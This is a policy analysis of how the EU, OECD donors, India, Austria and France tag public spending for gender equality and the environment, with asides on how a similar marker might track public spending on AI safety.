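The member states agreed a partial negotiating mandate on 26 June 2026, leaving some provisions open. Their text keeps the three-level scale and asks the Commission for several documents by November 2026, including detailed definitions of the indicators and guidance on avoiding environmental harm. EUbusiness' *Council backs boost for nature and climate in EU budget spending* (2026) called the agreement a positive signal for environmental spending but said gaps remained.

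The European Parliament wants better reporting on results but has warned against an excessive administrative burden on recipients of EU money. In April it adopted a resolution on the budget as a whole, the *Interim report on the proposal for the multiannual financial framework for 2028-2034* (2026). Its environment committee backed more funding for nature on 2 July, according to *European Parliament’s Environment Committee supports major boost for nature funding* (2026), an EUbusiness article sponsored by the environmental organisation WWF.

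The Performance Regulation was still a draft in September, when Parliament's employment committee adopted a new opinion that differed in substance from its March opinion. The Brussels Times' *Why the Performance Regulation in next EU budget matters for Roma integration* (2026) reports that five party groups, from the centre-right to the Left, supported the new opinion. The article warns that inequalities between Roma and the majority population could go unnoticed if nobody measures them.

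The Commission intends to let countries submit their draft spending plans from June 2027. Any fields for AI safety would need to be on the list by then for countries to use them from the start.

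## Gender equality scores in aid and in the EU budget

The EU's draft tracking system uses scores instead of percentages for gender equality. The EU adapted these scores from the OECD's gender equality marker, which has the same scale as the Rio markers. Since 2016 the OECD's marker has had minimum criteria for each score, so an official can check a project against a list instead of relying only on its stated aims.

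The OECD (2025) left the criteria unchanged in the latest edition of its handbook on the gender marker. Grabowski and Essick (2020), in *Are They Really Gender Equality Projects?*, a study published by Oxfam, list what a project needs for a score of 1:

- a gender analysis, which examines how women's and men's roles, needs and access to resources differ where the project will take place;
- a design that reflects the findings and avoids making inequality worse ("do no harm");
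- at least one explicit gender equality objective, with at least one indicator to track it;
- data broken down by sex where this applies;
- a commitment to monitor and report the results for gender equality.

A project should meet all five, including the indicator, which is optional under the Rio markers. The gender handbook also recommends a gender analysis for every project, even one that scores 0, so that the donor can check whether the project would do harm.

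### A checklist with no minimum share

Two transport projects in the handbook show the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1. The planners of a railway carry out a gender analysis but set no gender objective and include no measures for women, so the railway scores 0. A metro line scores 1 because its planners want more women to use it and add street lighting around the stations and shop space for businesses owned by women. A project doesn't qualify for a 1 just because half of the people it helps are women.

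The criteria check whether a programme includes gender work but don't measure how much. A solar power programme in Guyana, funded by Norway, trains women to install panels and tracks how many of them find work. This work takes up 1 percent of the budget, but the OECD accepts a score of 1 for the whole programme and counts all of its money as finance with gender equality objectives. The same handbook allows donors to score a large infrastructure project 0 if only a few of its activities concern gender. Two donors could therefore cite the same guidance for a programme like Guyana's, with one reporting all of its money as gender equality finance and the other reporting none.

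The OECD counts whole projects to keep scoring simple, so that donors screen more of their aid. In one OECD example, a $1.5 million programme modernises schools and spends $200,000 of this on dormitories for female students. Scoring the programme as a whole adds $1.5 million to the total for score 1, while scoring it by component would add only $200,000, all of it to the total for score 2.

A safety marker could use a similar checklist that requires a risk analysis, an explicit safety objective and an indicator such as the number of faults fixed. TrustLLM, the European language model project, might pass because of its bias dataset and test platform. But without a minimum share of spending on safety, a project that spent 1 percent of its budget on testing and the rest on training a larger model could also pass.

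### Oxfam's re-scoring of 72 projects

Grabowski and Essick examined 72 projects, worth $6.28 billion in total, that seven large donors had presented as gender equality projects. They generally chose the largest project in each sector for which they could find public documents. They then split the OECD's criteria into seven yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Share of projects that passed |
|---|---|
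| Is there a gender analysis? | 72% |
| Does the design reflect it, or address different needs? | 79% |
| Is there a do-no-harm approach? | 21% |
| Is there a gender equality objective? | 57% |
| Is there a gender-specific indicator? | 54% |
| Are data broken down by sex? | 51% |
| Has the project assessed its gender results, or does it plan to? | 47% |

Only two projects (3 percent) passed all seven questions. The do-no-harm question was the hardest, but most projects would have failed without it, since 82 percent failed at least two questions. More than two fifths had no explicit gender equality objective in their public documents, which is a basic failing because the marker is meant to record objectives.

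The researchers also checked whether each project's score matched its main objective, and found that 17 scores (24 percent) were wrong. Fourteen projects were scored 2 although gender equality was not their main objective, and three were scored 1 although it was. The World Bank does not use the OECD's marker, so the researchers gave its projects the scores that fitted, which therefore could not count as errors. Without the World Bank's projects, the error rate is about 28 percent. Both rates leave out any projects that were scored 1 but deserved a 0, because the researchers asked only about the main objective.

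The sample was small and not random, so these rates may not hold for gender-marked aid in general. Missing documents probably lowered some results. France's development agency did worst on the OECD's criteria and ranked last of the seven donors on an index of aid transparency. The United Kingdom and the World Bank led on both measures. Grabowski and Essick point out that a lack of transparency can't fully explain the results. Canada, for example, ranked third for transparency but only fifth on the criteria.

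### Four scores for the EU budget

Until a few years ago, the EU did not know how much of its budget supported gender equality. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021), only 10 of 58 spending programmes gave a financial estimate in 2020, and the Commission's departments used different methods, so nobody could add the estimates up. The auditors recommended a tracking system for all programmes by December 2022, and annual reports on money and results. They also asked the Commission to consider whether a percentage of the budget after 2027 should support gender equality.

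The Commission replied that it was already developing a method and would introduce it in stages. It warned that the programme laws agreed for 2021–2027 would limit what it could do, because they fixed the programmes' objectives, their indicators and the data countries had to report.

The Commission first used the new method when it prepared the 2023 budget, then applied it to 2021 and 2022. The European Parliament's *2024 budget* (2025), a resolution reviewing the method, describes its four scores. Scores of 2 and 1 mean the same as on the OECD's scale, and 0 is for activities expected to have no significant effect on gender equality. The Commission added 0\*, for activities with a likely positive effect that is not yet clear.

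The Commission also scores spending at the most detailed level it can, so a single programme may have several scores. For example, €15.4 million of the €23 million in a 2025 funding call on violence against women and children had a score of 2. Scoring parts separately makes it less likely that a whole programme will be counted in the total because of a small gender component.

### Two ways to add up the 2024 scores

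For 2024, the European Commission's *Gender equality mainstreaming* gives 2.7 percent of the budget a score of 2, 16.8 percent a score of 1, 15.7 percent a score of 0\* and 64.8 percent a score of 0. The Commission counts scores 2 and 1 in full, which gives 19.5 percent, or €38 billion. If it counted score 1 at 40 percent, as it does for a moderate contribution to climate action, the result would be:

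2.7 + (0.40 × 16.8) = 9.4 percent

That is about €18 billion, less than half the published amount. A 40 percent coefficient would be as arbitrary for gender equality as it is for climate, so 9.4 percent is not the true figure either. But because the EU uses different methods for climate and gender equality, its published shares for the two can't be compared.

The Commission called the 19.5 percent a significant increase. The table shows each year's figures as the Commission first reported them.

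| Year | Budget, € billion | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0\* | Score 0 | Scores 2 and 1, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 352 | 1% | 3% | 95% | 1% | 10.8 |
| 2022 | 321 | 2% | 9% | 73% | 16% | 37.8 |
| 2023 | 427 | 2% | 9% | 20% | 69% | 48.0 |
| 2024 | 195 | 2.7% | 16.8% | 15.7% | 64.8% | 38.0 |

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of the EU budget counted as supporting gender equality rose from about 11 to 19.5 percent, while the amount fell from €48 billion to €38 billion. The total budget had shrunk by more than half, mainly because the EU had finished committing money from its COVID-19 recovery fund. That fund supplied only €8.4 billion of the 2023 gender total, so its end reduced the total budget far more than the gender total. Excluding the fund, the gender total fell from €39.6 billion to €38 billion. Parliament concluded that comparing years had little value because data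 had been so limited at the start.

### Where the money scored 0\* went

Each year the Commission reviews its past scores, especially 0\*, using newer information about the projects. After the review published in 2025, it reported that 12 percent of the 2021–2024 budget had contributed to gender equality, 5 percent still had a 0\*, and 83 percent had a 0. These revised figures cover all four years combined and don't replace the 19.5 percent for 2024 alone.

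The Commission's percentages and Parliament's budget totals allow a rough estimate of how the review changed the scores. Amounts are in billions of euros.

| Score, 2021–2024 | As first reported | After the review | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 135 | 158 | +24 |
| 0\* | 685 | 65 | −620 |
| 0 | 476 | 1,075 | +599 |

The changes don't quite cancel out because the published percentages are rounded. About €620 billion left the 0\* category, which the Commission had used for spending likely to help gender equality, and the gender total grew by only €24 billion, or 4 percent of that amount. Nearly all the rest moved to 0, which means the Commission decided it had no significant bearing on gender equality.

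Farm policy is the Commission's main example of the change. The Commission had scored the policy 0\*, but after reassessing the measures with a focus on gender equality, it split the spending for 2021–2024 between scores 1 and 0. The first published figures for 2024 already included this change. Farm policy probably accounts for less than a third of the money moved out of 0\*, since the part of the budget that contains it was about €58 billion in 2025, or roughly €170 billion over three years at that level.

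The gender marker is based on stated objectives, so farm payments can score 0 even if they affect women and men differently. In their 2021 report, the auditors called direct payments to farmers "gender-blind" because the law for 2014–2020 did not take gender equality into account. Commission figures suggested that men received about three fifths of this income support, women one eighth, and companies the rest. In Sweden, women made up 16 percent of applicants in 2019 but received 7 percent of the support. The payments depend on land area, and women tend to have smaller farms, so the rules can produce this gap even when they treat all applicants the same.

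### The figures for 2025

In its June 2026 report, the European Commission gives 1 percent of the 2025 budget a score of 2, 19 percent a score of 1, 5 percent a score of 0\* and 76 percent a score of 0. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. Spending scored 2 or 1 came to €37.5 billion, almost 20 percent of the budget.

The Commission presents this as a "solid continuation" of 2024. The combined share stayed almost the same, but the share with gender equality as the principal objective fell from 2.7 to about 1 percent, or from around €5 billion to perhaps €2 billion. Counting both scores in full hides this change, because moving money from score 2 to score 1 doesn't affect the total. With a 40 percent coefficient for score 1, the combined share would have fallen from 9.4 percent to between 8 and 9 percent.

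The Commission reports that 13 percent of the 2021–2025 budget, or €190 billion, contributed to gender equality, while 3 percent scored 0\* and 84 percent scored 0. The €190 billion is about €6 billion less than the sum of the earlier total for 2021–2024 and the 2025 figure. The latest review therefore seems to have removed more from the 2021–2024 gender total than it added, even though it again reduced the amount scored 0\*.

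### Parliament's demands

In a resolution adopted in November 2025, Parliament called the method useful but criticised the Commission for scoring spending too late to influence how a programme is designed or how much money it receives. The OECD similarly tells aid donors that their marker works best as a "live tool", used while they can still change a project substantially.

The resolution also objects that the EU method, unlike the OECD's marker, has no score for negative effects. This comparison is not quite right, since the lowest score on the OECD's scale is also 0. The OECD relies on the gender analysis and the do-no-harm rule to prevent harm, and Oxfam's results suggest that donors often neglect the rule or at least fail to document that they follow it.

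The European Parliament asked the Commission to reserve a minimum share of the EU budget for activities with a score of 2, and to explore a target for scores 2 and 1 combined. The committee's draft, in Parliament's *Report on the 2024 budget* (2025), had asked for a "legally binding" minimum. The adopted text leaves out those words and adds that promoting gender equality should not reduce investment in critical sectors, in a passage that refers to defence and competitiveness.

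An authority could meet the proposed combined target by raising scores from 0 to 1, because each activity's full budget would then count toward the total. The proposed minimum for score 2 would exclude those activities, but it would give officials a reason to claim that gender equality was the main purpose of projects with other aims.

### A proposed system without 0\*

The Commission's draft for 2028–2034 drops 0\* and keeps scores 2, 1 and 0. It sets no spending target for gender equality, although it has one for climate and the environment. In a 2026 policy brief on the draft, *Making the next EU budget work for gender equality and women’s rights*, the European Institute for Gender Equality (EIGE), an EU agency, describes gender equality as the least institutionalised of the budget's cross-cutting priorities.

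Of the 543 intervention fields in the draft, 15 automatically have a gender score of 2. Four concern renovation and construction, and EIGE argues that these appear to aim mainly at saving energy. One of the four covers the deep renovation of social infrastructure such as preschools and care centres. Affordable childcare may well help women take paid work, but insulating an existing nursery does not necessarily create more places. The indicators for this field measure energy, climate resilience and the number of users. EIGE would give this kind of work a 1.

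The draft also has no mandatory criteria for the scores. The Commission's staff who manage aid already have more detailed instructions. The European Commission's *How to Apply the OECD-DAC Gender Equality Policy Marker* covers the gender analysis, the objectives and the breakdown of data by sex. EIGE wants comparable requirements for the whole EU budget, including a check that activities scored 0 do no harm. It also proposes that:

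- officials justify and document every score;
- someone checks during and after the work whether the expected contribution took place;
- the EU either restores 0\* or creates a score for activities that have no gender objective but can show that they took gender into account.

Requiring officials to justify their scores would help only if they had enough space to do so. Countries would have to score each activity in their national spending plans and explain how they expect it to contribute to gender equality. But according to EIGE, the proposed law on the plans limits the explanation for the whole plan to 5,000 characters.

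EIGE and the Commission also disagree about which programmes should follow the gender rules. The draft leaves out several, including those for transport networks and nuclear research. The Commission argues that these deal with technical or regulatory matters and have no significant bearing on gender equality. EIGE replies that even nuclear research has a gender dimension, since men dominate the field and the EU has promised to encourage more women to enter science. The Commission could later add programmes to the list, or remove them, without a full legislative procedure.

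### Holding category or deferred judgement

EIGE argues that 0\* should be restored because officials sometimes lack the evidence to choose between 0 and 1. Without an intermediate score, they would have to guess, and the total could be too high or too low. For example, the Ukraine Facility and a similar fund for the Western Balkans started work only in the second half of 2024, so the Commission gave both a 0\*. Excluding the two funds would have raised the gender share for 2024 from 19.5 to 21.5 percent and cut the 0\* share from 15.7 to 6.6 percent.

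A score of 0\* adds nothing to the total until the Commission changes it, so an authority gains nothing by leaving the score at 0\*. By contrast, the 40 percent for frontier research in the EU's draft list counts toward the total while it is still provisional.

In its June 2026 report, the Commission defends the remaining 5 percent as a "normal and expected level". It says that 0\* now applies only to projects whose effect takes time to establish, such as research under Horizon Europe. Many of these projects must consider differences between women and men in their research, but the Commission can only check afterwards how they did so. This is a reasonable use of the category, though it is somewhat at odds with the Commission's proposal to abolish the category from 2028.

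For the first two years, the Commission seems to have used 0\* mostly as a default for spending that officials had not yet examined properly. The score means that spending is likely to help gender equality, but nobody could have had good evidence of that for 95 percent of the 2021 budget, and later reviews moved nearly all of that money to 0. The OECD tells donors to leave the field blank in such cases. That would have been more honest, because a blank does not imply that the spending is likely to help.

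A score of 0\* can be useful as a temporary score, but in 2021 and 2022 it mainly delayed the decision. To prevent this, the EU could leave the score blank for activities that nobody has examined and allow 0\* only where an official names the missing evidence and sets a date for reviewing it. If the evidence was still missing on that date, the score would become 0. A safety marker would probably need the same rule for basic research on how neural networks learn, which might later help developers control AI systems, make them more powerful, or both.

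## National gender budgets: India's percentage bands and Austria's objectives

India has tagged public spending for women since 2005–06, long before the EU began scoring its budget. Each year the government publishes a Gender Budget Statement totalling the money that ministries expect to benefit women and girls. Austria's constitution requires the state to pursue equality between women and men in its budgeting. Austrian ministries set equality objectives but mostly don't report how much they spend on them.

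### How India arrives at a total

India's gender budget statement for 2026–27 totals ₹5.01 trillion, or 9.4 percent of the national budget. According to News On AIR's *Gender Budget allocation rises to Rs 5.01 lakh crore in Union Budget* (2026), the total is 11.55 percent higher than a year earlier, and 53 ministries and departments contributed, up from 49.

The statement has three parts, which group schemes by the share of their money that goes to women and girls. The figures below, in billions of rupees, come from the Ministry of Finance's *Expenditure Profile 2026-2027* (2026).

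| Part | Share for women and girls | 2025–26, original budget | 2025–26, revised | 2026–27, original budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1,023 | 721 | 1,077 |
| B | 30–99% | 3,225 | 3,033 | 3,634 |
| C | below 30% | 243 | 225 | 298 |
| Total | | 4,490 | 3,979 | 5,009 |

These bands determine only which part of the statement a scheme appears in. Ministries report the amount that counts for each scheme themselves, whereas the EU calculates it with coefficients. If a ministry decides that 35 percent of a ₹10 billion scheme benefits women, ₹3.5 billion enters the total.

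The Ministry of Finance compiles the statement from figures that other ministries supply. It publishes the amounts without the percentages or the reasons for them, but readers can work out some percentages from other tables in the same document. The main school programme, Samagra Shiksha, draws ₹421 billion from a dedicated education fund, and the amount in the gender statement is exactly 30 percent of that. The share is the same for school meals and for the Skill India training programme. Officials probably chose 30 percent as the lowest share that qualifies for Part B. It can't be a head count, because girls make up nearly half of India's pupils.

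The boundary between Parts B and C used to be unclear. In the Ministry of Finance's *Gender Budget* for 2024–25, Part B started at 30 percent and Part C covered shares "up to 30%", so a scheme at exactly 30 percent fitted both.

### Houses counted in full

Part A of India's gender budget should contain only schemes that are entirely for women and girls, yet 69 percent of its money for 2026–27 is for housing. The rural and urban housing programmes and an interest subsidy for urban homes account for ₹742 billion, counted at 100 percent.

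The usual argument for including the housing programmes is that they help women own homes. This does benefit women, because a woman whose name is on the title is harder to evict. But husbands and sons live in these houses too, and a share of 100 percent does not account for how they benefit. Under the OECD's gender marker, the programmes would probably score 1 at most, because they exist mainly to house poor families.

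If the government counted half of the housing money instead, the overall total would fall only from 9.4 to 8.7 percent of the budget. Part A would shrink far more, because housing would move to Part B and only ₹335 billion would remain. Most of that is for rural livelihoods and cooking gas connections. Mission Shakti, the main programme for protecting and empowering women, gets ₹32 billion.

### Why the total grew

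In 2025–26 India's gender budget rose by 37.3 percent, and its share of national spending rose from 6.8 to 8.9 percent, according to Policy Circle's *Rhetoric and reality*. Most of this increase came from a change in what the government counted. The Ministry of Finance's *Gender Budget* for 2025–26 includes ₹1,076 billion for free food grain, which had no entry in the original 2024–25 figures. The programme already existed, since the same document lists ₹1,015 billion of spending on it in 2023–24. Without the grain, the gender budget would have grown by about 4 percent.

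The following year, Jal Jeevan Mission, the government's programme for piping water to rural homes, had a similar effect. Planned spending on it barely changed, from ₹670 billion in 2025–26 to ₹677 billion in 2026–27, according to PRS's *Analysis of Expenditure 2026-27*. But the amount counted for women rose from ₹205 billion to ₹330 billion, or from about 31 to 49 percent of the programme. If the share had stayed the same, the gender total for 2026–27 would be about ₹123 billion lower, and that year's increase in the total would be roughly a quarter smaller.

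The economist Dipa Sinha, quoted in The Federal's *Gender Budget 2026 shrinks at revised stage, exposing Rs 51,000 crore gap*, calls such choices arbitrary. She accepts a share based on the proportion of women among the workers in a rural jobs scheme, but sees no comparable basis for tap water. She says the share rose from 30 to 80 percent, but those figures are too high. The new share of 49 percent is close to women's share of the population, which is at least a recognisable rule. One could also argue for a much higher share, because women do most of the water-carrying in homes without a tap. The published statement doesn't give the ministry's reasoning, so outsiders can't check it.

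The statement also includes India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. The 2025–26 edition put ₹6.6 billion of the mission's budget in Part B, for shares of at least 30 percent. The next edition lists the same ₹6.6 billion for the same year in Part C, for shares below 30 percent. This and other schemes' moves raised Part C's total for 2025–26 from ₹168 billion to ₹243 billion, while the overall total stayed the same. Neither edition includes an explanation of what the AI money does for women.

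### What happened to the tagged money

In India's revised budget for 2025–26, the gender budget fell by 11.4 percent from the original plan, while all other spending fell by 1.1 percent. Tagged money made up less than a tenth of the original budget but about half of the net cut. If tagging protected spending, tagged schemes should have been cut less than others.

Housing accounts for most of the fall. The government had planned to spend ₹781 billion on the housing schemes in Part A but cut this to ₹403 billion. The year before, it had planned ₹807 billion and spent ₹382 billion. The total for 2026–27 includes ₹742 billion for housing, so the published figure may again be well above what the government spends. The revised figures for 2025–26 also count ₹83 billion for tap water as money for women, although PRS reports that the states had received no funds from the programme by February 2026.

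Sinha attributes the cuts to lower-than-expected tax revenue and the government's priority of reducing its deficit. The comparison is flawed because the gender budget contains many building programmes that a government can delay, while the rest of the budget includes interest payments that it can't. It also covers only one year, and nobody knows how deep the cuts would have been without a gender statement. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the label protected these schemes much.

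The statement also does not show what the money achieved. CPPR's *Union Budget 2026 a review of gender budget allocations*, an article by a policy analyst at an Indian think tank, gives the example of Palna, a crèche scheme under Mission Shakti. Of the 14,599 centres approved by 2025, only about 2,820 to 3,100 were fully functional.

### Austria's objectives and indicators

Austria introduced its current system through a budget reform that took effect in stages from 2009 to 2013. The Austrian finance ministry describes it in its first annual overview of the subject, the Bundesministerium für Finanzen's *Gender Budgeting* (2026). The system works in four steps:

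1. For each chapter of the federal budget, the responsible ministry sets at least one objective for equality between women and men. Four chapters, for which the government considers this impossible, are exempt.
2. It chooses indicators and gives each one a target for the coming years.
3. It lists measures that should help to reach the objective.
4. Every year it evaluates its own results.

The labour chapter's objective is to bring more women into work. *Gender Budgeting* (Berger, 2025) lists a training programme for women in crafts and technology as one of the measures. The main indicator is women's employment rate, which was 67.8 percent in 2022, with a target of at least 69.4 percent for 2025.

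In the evaluation, each objective receives one of five grades, from "exceeded" to "not achieved". A central office, now part of the Federal Chancellery, combines the results in a report that parliament receives each October.

The budget for 2027 and 2028 has 34 equality objectives in 31 chapters. The table shows some of the indicators.

| Budget chapter | Indicator | 2025 | Target for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
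| Taxes | Gap between women's and men's hourly pay | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| Education | Women among heads of federal schools | 41.9% | 45.0% |
| Women, science and research | Women among university professors | 32.6% | 34.0% |
| Women, science and research | Districts with a subsidised women's advice centre | 100% | 90% |
| Finance administration | Sick days per female employee | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| Economy | Female apprentices in women's three most common trades | 32.1% | 32.1% |

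Some of these figures let a reader hold a ministry to account. The share of women among heads of federal schools was 44.0 percent in 2023, so it has moved away from its target, which a spending total would not have shown. Other targets require no improvement. The finance ministry would meet its target for sick days even if women took slightly more of them, and the target for advice centres would be met even if they disappeared from a tenth of districts. The economy ministry wants to make apprenticeships less segregated by sex, but its target is to keep the corresponding indicator at its current level.

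*Bericht zur Wirkungsorientierung 2024*, an analysis of the government's evaluation report by the Austrian parliament's budget office (the Budgetdienst), questions how ambitious the targets are, especially where ministries have rated the same objective as achieved for several years running. Ministries choose their own objectives, set the targets and grade the results, so one would expect easy targets, much as self-assessment leads to overtagging in climate aid.

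### A question about money

In June 2026 an Austrian member of parliament asked the finance minister what one of these objectives cost. The objective, to have motivated and productive staff in the ministry, has counted as an equality objective since 2017. The minister replied that the government has no overview of spending on equality and does not currently plan to tag it (Marterbauer, 2026). He wrote that outcome budgeting is deliberately based on results instead of money, and that officials can't assign a measure's cost to one objective because a single measure can serve several.

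He could cite only small amounts, including about €38,000 for leadership courses and similar training in the first half of 2026 and €14,106 for health promotion in the ministry's headquarters in 2025. The largest training item was a compulsory course for team leaders, which isn't specifically for women.

He is right that any division of a shared cost involves a convention, and India's tap water shows how much the result can depend on it. But an approximate figure is possible, and the EU and India both publish one. Austria's approach would be easier to defend if it showed which measures work. Marterbauer says that the government doesn't classify individual measures as effective or ineffective, and that a missed target doesn't prove a measure failed, because other measures and outside events also matter. The government therefore can't report either what it spends on equality or which part of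 the spending helped.

According to the finance ministry's overview, the chapters on taxes and finance administration list no measures that contribute substantially to equality, so their objectives have no measures linked to them. Marterbauer's reply names several initiatives in finance administration, including support for women in leadership programmes, but refers readers to the same overview for details of measures.

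It is also unclear whether outcome budgeting has made Austria more equal. The gender pay gap narrowed from 22.2 percent in 2014 to 17.6 percent in 2024, but it is still well above the EU average of 11.1 percent. The share of employed women who work part-time rose slightly, from 48.3 percent in 2014 to 49.6 percent in 2025. Neither trend is strong evidence about the budget system's effect, because many other things affect wages and working hours, and we can't observe how Austria would have changed without equality objectives.

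### A total to quote or a target to check

Critics in each country want something close to what the other has. The CPPR article argues that India should go beyond counting schemes with female beneficiaries and assess the results of the largest ones. Parlament Österreich's *Anfrage zur Weiterentwicklung des Gender Budgeting in Österreich* asks the parliamentary budget office how a gender budget statement could fit into Austria's existing system. Austria's new overview already contains a few sums, such as €55 million for the women's budget and more than €500 million a year for childcare places.

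Percentage bands and objectives together would still not show who gains and who loses from a budget as a whole. The Austrian think tank Momentum Institut tried to estimate this for the government's current savings programme. According to its *Gender Budgeting Report* (2026), women bear 43 percent of the cuts and receive 52 percent of the additional spending and tax relief, though the balance shifts against them from 2028. Such estimates require assumptions about who uses each public service, but they include spending not labelled as being for women.

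For AI safety, the Indian method would produce a number quickly. A ministry could declare that 30 percent of a national AI programme serves safety and report that amount in its next budget. A year later it could double the figure by declaring 60 percent, without funding any more tests. Under the Austrian method, the ministry would instead commit to an objective, such as having outside testers examine every publicly funded model before its release, and report the share of models tested. Anyone could check that share without agreeing on what percentage of the programme counts as safety spending. But if the ministry could choose its own indicator, it might choose one that is easier to meet, such as the number of staff who had attended a safety course.

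## France's green budget, which also tags harmful spending

France's state budget has a label for spending that harms the environment, whereas the climate and gender markers used in aid and in the EU budget have no score below 0. Since autumn 2020, the government has attached a "green budget" to each finance bill, the draft law that sets the state's taxes and spending for the next year. The green budget rates spending and tax breaks by their expected effect on the environment.

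Government inspectors designed the method in a 2019 report, available from Vie publique, the French state's public information site. They interviewed about a hundred people and found almost no published methods for identifying unfavourable spending. They also needed a way to rate policies that help one environmental aim but damage another.

### From six ratings to one label

The inspectors chose six aims, modelled on the EU taxonomy, a list of sustainable activities that was still under discussion at the time:

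- limiting climate change;
- adapting to it and preventing natural disasters;
- managing water;
- reducing waste and reusing materials;
- fighting pollution;
- protecting biodiversity and natural land.

Officials from the economy and ecological transition ministries rate each budget line separately on each aim. Favourable ratings run from 1 to 3, the highest. According to an opinion on the method by the Comité pour l'économie verte, an advisory body, a 3 is for spending whose main objective is environmental. A 2 is for an indirect benefit, and a 1 is for a benefit that is disputed or may not last. Spending without a significant effect gets a 0. All harmful spending gets −1, whether it does a little damage or a lot.

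The ratings also depend on a counterfactual, an assumption about what would happen without the spending. Officials then combine the six ratings into one label:

| Ratings on the six aims | Overall label |
|---|---|
| Favourable on at least one, unfavourable on none | Favourable |
| Favourable on at least one, unfavourable on at least one | Mixed |
| Unfavourable on at least one, favourable on none | Unfavourable |
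| No significant effect on any | Neutral |

The label normally applies to the whole amount, but for a few kinds of spending, officials count a fixed share instead. General building renovation, for example, counts as 23 percent green (Martini 2025, *France's Green Budget for 2026*), so a €10 million renovation would add €2.3 million to the favourable total.

French officials can give different ratings to money that passes through a single agency. In 2025 they rated €0.7 billion of the transport infrastructure agency's funding favourable, for public transport and the renewal of existing railways. They rated another €1 billion, for new railways and waterways, mixed, presumably because construction takes up land and disturbs habitats. The EU's draft list for 2028–2034 would count new railways at 100 percent and record no damage.

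### The totals, and the large neutral share

The table compares the 2026 edition with what France actually spent in 2025. The 2025 figures, which exclude tax breaks, come from the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi relatif aux résultats de la gestion*, a government bill of April 2026 that closes the year's accounts. Amounts are in billions of euros.

| Label | Spent in 2025, without tax breaks | Planned for 2026 |
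|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 36.1 | 41 |
| Mixed | 2.4 | 8 |
| Unfavourable | 2.6 | 5 |
| Neutral | 357.6 | about 440 |
| Not rated | 89.4 | about 95 |
| Total | 488.2 | 589 |

Martini describes neutral spending in 2026 as 91 percent of the total, "or some EUR440bn", but €440 billion is only 75 percent of the €589 billion total. The remaining €95 billion or so is probably spending that officials did not rate, since they left a similar amount unrated in 2025 for lack of information. Separating unrated spending from neutral spending follows the same logic as the OECD's blank field, but summaries that group about 90 percent of the budget together lose this distinction.

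The government treats mixed spending generously in its headline figure by adding it to favourable spending. The Direction générale du Trésor's *Publication de la stratégie pluriannuelle des financements de la transition écologique (SPAFTE)* (2025), the press release for the 2026 edition, announces €45.8 billion of spending that is favourable on at least one aim. This total excludes the COVID-19 recovery plan, which may explain why it is lower than the €49 billion in the table. Counted the same way, spending that is unfavourable on at least one aim comes to €13 billion, including the €8 billion of mixed spending, but the press release does not give this figure.

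Martini doubts that so much of the budget is neutral. Health, education and military spending is mostly rated neutral, although the armed forces use about 1.5 percent of France's final energy, most of it from fossil fuels. The label would be useless if officials rated every such line unfavourable, including schools with gas boilers. But small errors still matter, because the neutral group is so large that moving 1 percent of it to unfavourable would nearly double the unfavourable total.

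### Cattle in the mountains

A rating can depend heavily on the system used, as one farm payment shows. In 2025 the French state spent €0.4 billion compensating farmers in mountains and other areas where natural conditions make farming difficult. Officials rated the payment unfavourable for limiting climate change, because the cattle it supports emit methane even when they graze at low density. The overall label is mixed, so the payment must have been rated favourable on at least one other aim, probably biodiversity, since grazing keeps mountain meadows open.

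The European Commission counted payments of this type in full towards its 2014–2020 climate total, but the EU's auditors would have counted none of them. France's green budget instead reports €0.4 billion of mixed spending.

The disagreement is partly about what would happen without the payments. If the herds disappeared, emissions would fall and forest might grow back, but if other farms raised the same number of cattle, methane emissions would fall little and the meadows could still be lost. Another difference is that the Commission's figure covered only climate, while France rates spending against six environmental aims.

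The French label seems the most informative of the three, because a reader who looks up the separate ratings can see that the payment does both good and harm. The Treasury's headline figure loses much of this information because it counts mixed spending in full. The cattle payments therefore add as much to it as they did to the Commission's climate total.

Even state inspectors find such ratings hard. IGF, the finance ministry's inspectorate, reports in a review that its rating exercise with the environment inspectorate ran into a "methodological disagreement". IGF also considers the French biodiversity office's work more ambitious than the green budget in what it concludes from the counterfactual.

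### Has the negative label changed decisions?

Unfavourable spending fell from €26.1 billion in 2023 to €8.1 billion in 2025, according to Institut Avant-garde (2025), a French think tank. The label probably explains little of this fall. The institute attributes the high figure for 2023 to emergency support for households when energy prices soared. The label did not prevent that support, which the government introduced in 2022, two years after it began labelling such spending. The support would probably have ended without the label once prices fell.

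In slides from October 2025, France's national audit institution, the Cour des comptes (2025), reports no known plan to reduce harmful subsidies. It lists several commitments that France has not kept, including a 2010 international biodiversity target. A later agreement moved the deadline for identifying harmful subsidies to 2025 and the deadline for removing them to 2030. The auditors add that the €8.1 billion leaves out other tax advantages that nobody monitors.

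Most of the unfavourable money seems to be in tax breaks. The original 2025 budget contained about €2.9 billion of unfavourable spending without them, so tax breaks account for roughly €5 billion of the €8.1 billion. This is only an estimate, because the two figures may rest on slightly different ratings. The large share in tax breaks matters because a tax break can continue until somebody changes the law, whereas a ministry needs new money in every budget.

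Parliament has removed some tax advantages for fossil fuels. The 2025 budget ended the reduced VAT rate on buying and installing gas boilers. A government strategy document on Vie publique describes this as a way to encourage households to switch to alternatives such as heat pumps. The green budget may have made the tax break easier to spot, but there is no evidence that it prompted the decision.

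An unfavourable label also does not mean that the spending should be cut. The largest unfavourable item in 2025, at €1 billion, supported electricity in places not connected to the mainland grid, such as the overseas territories. A government may want to keep this support, even though island power stations burn oil, so that islanders pay the same price for electricity as everyone else. Other unfavourable items included €0.6 billion for space exploration and €0.4 billion for air navigation.

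The debate over the 2027 budget suggests that attention still goes mainly to favourable spending. *Niches fiscales pour l'aérien, hausse du Fonds vert* (Poirier, 2026) reports that when parliament began work on the budget in October 2026, the government was presenting stable funding for the environment as a "notable effort". Funding for helpful projects can be stable however much the state spends on harmful ones.

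### Changes in method and coverage

The most serious accusation against the green budget is that the government has made it look greener by changing the rating method. In a 2026 amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, members of the left-wing opposition party La France insoumise complain that spending rated "neutral" one year was rated "green" the next. They want the government to justify each neutral rating.

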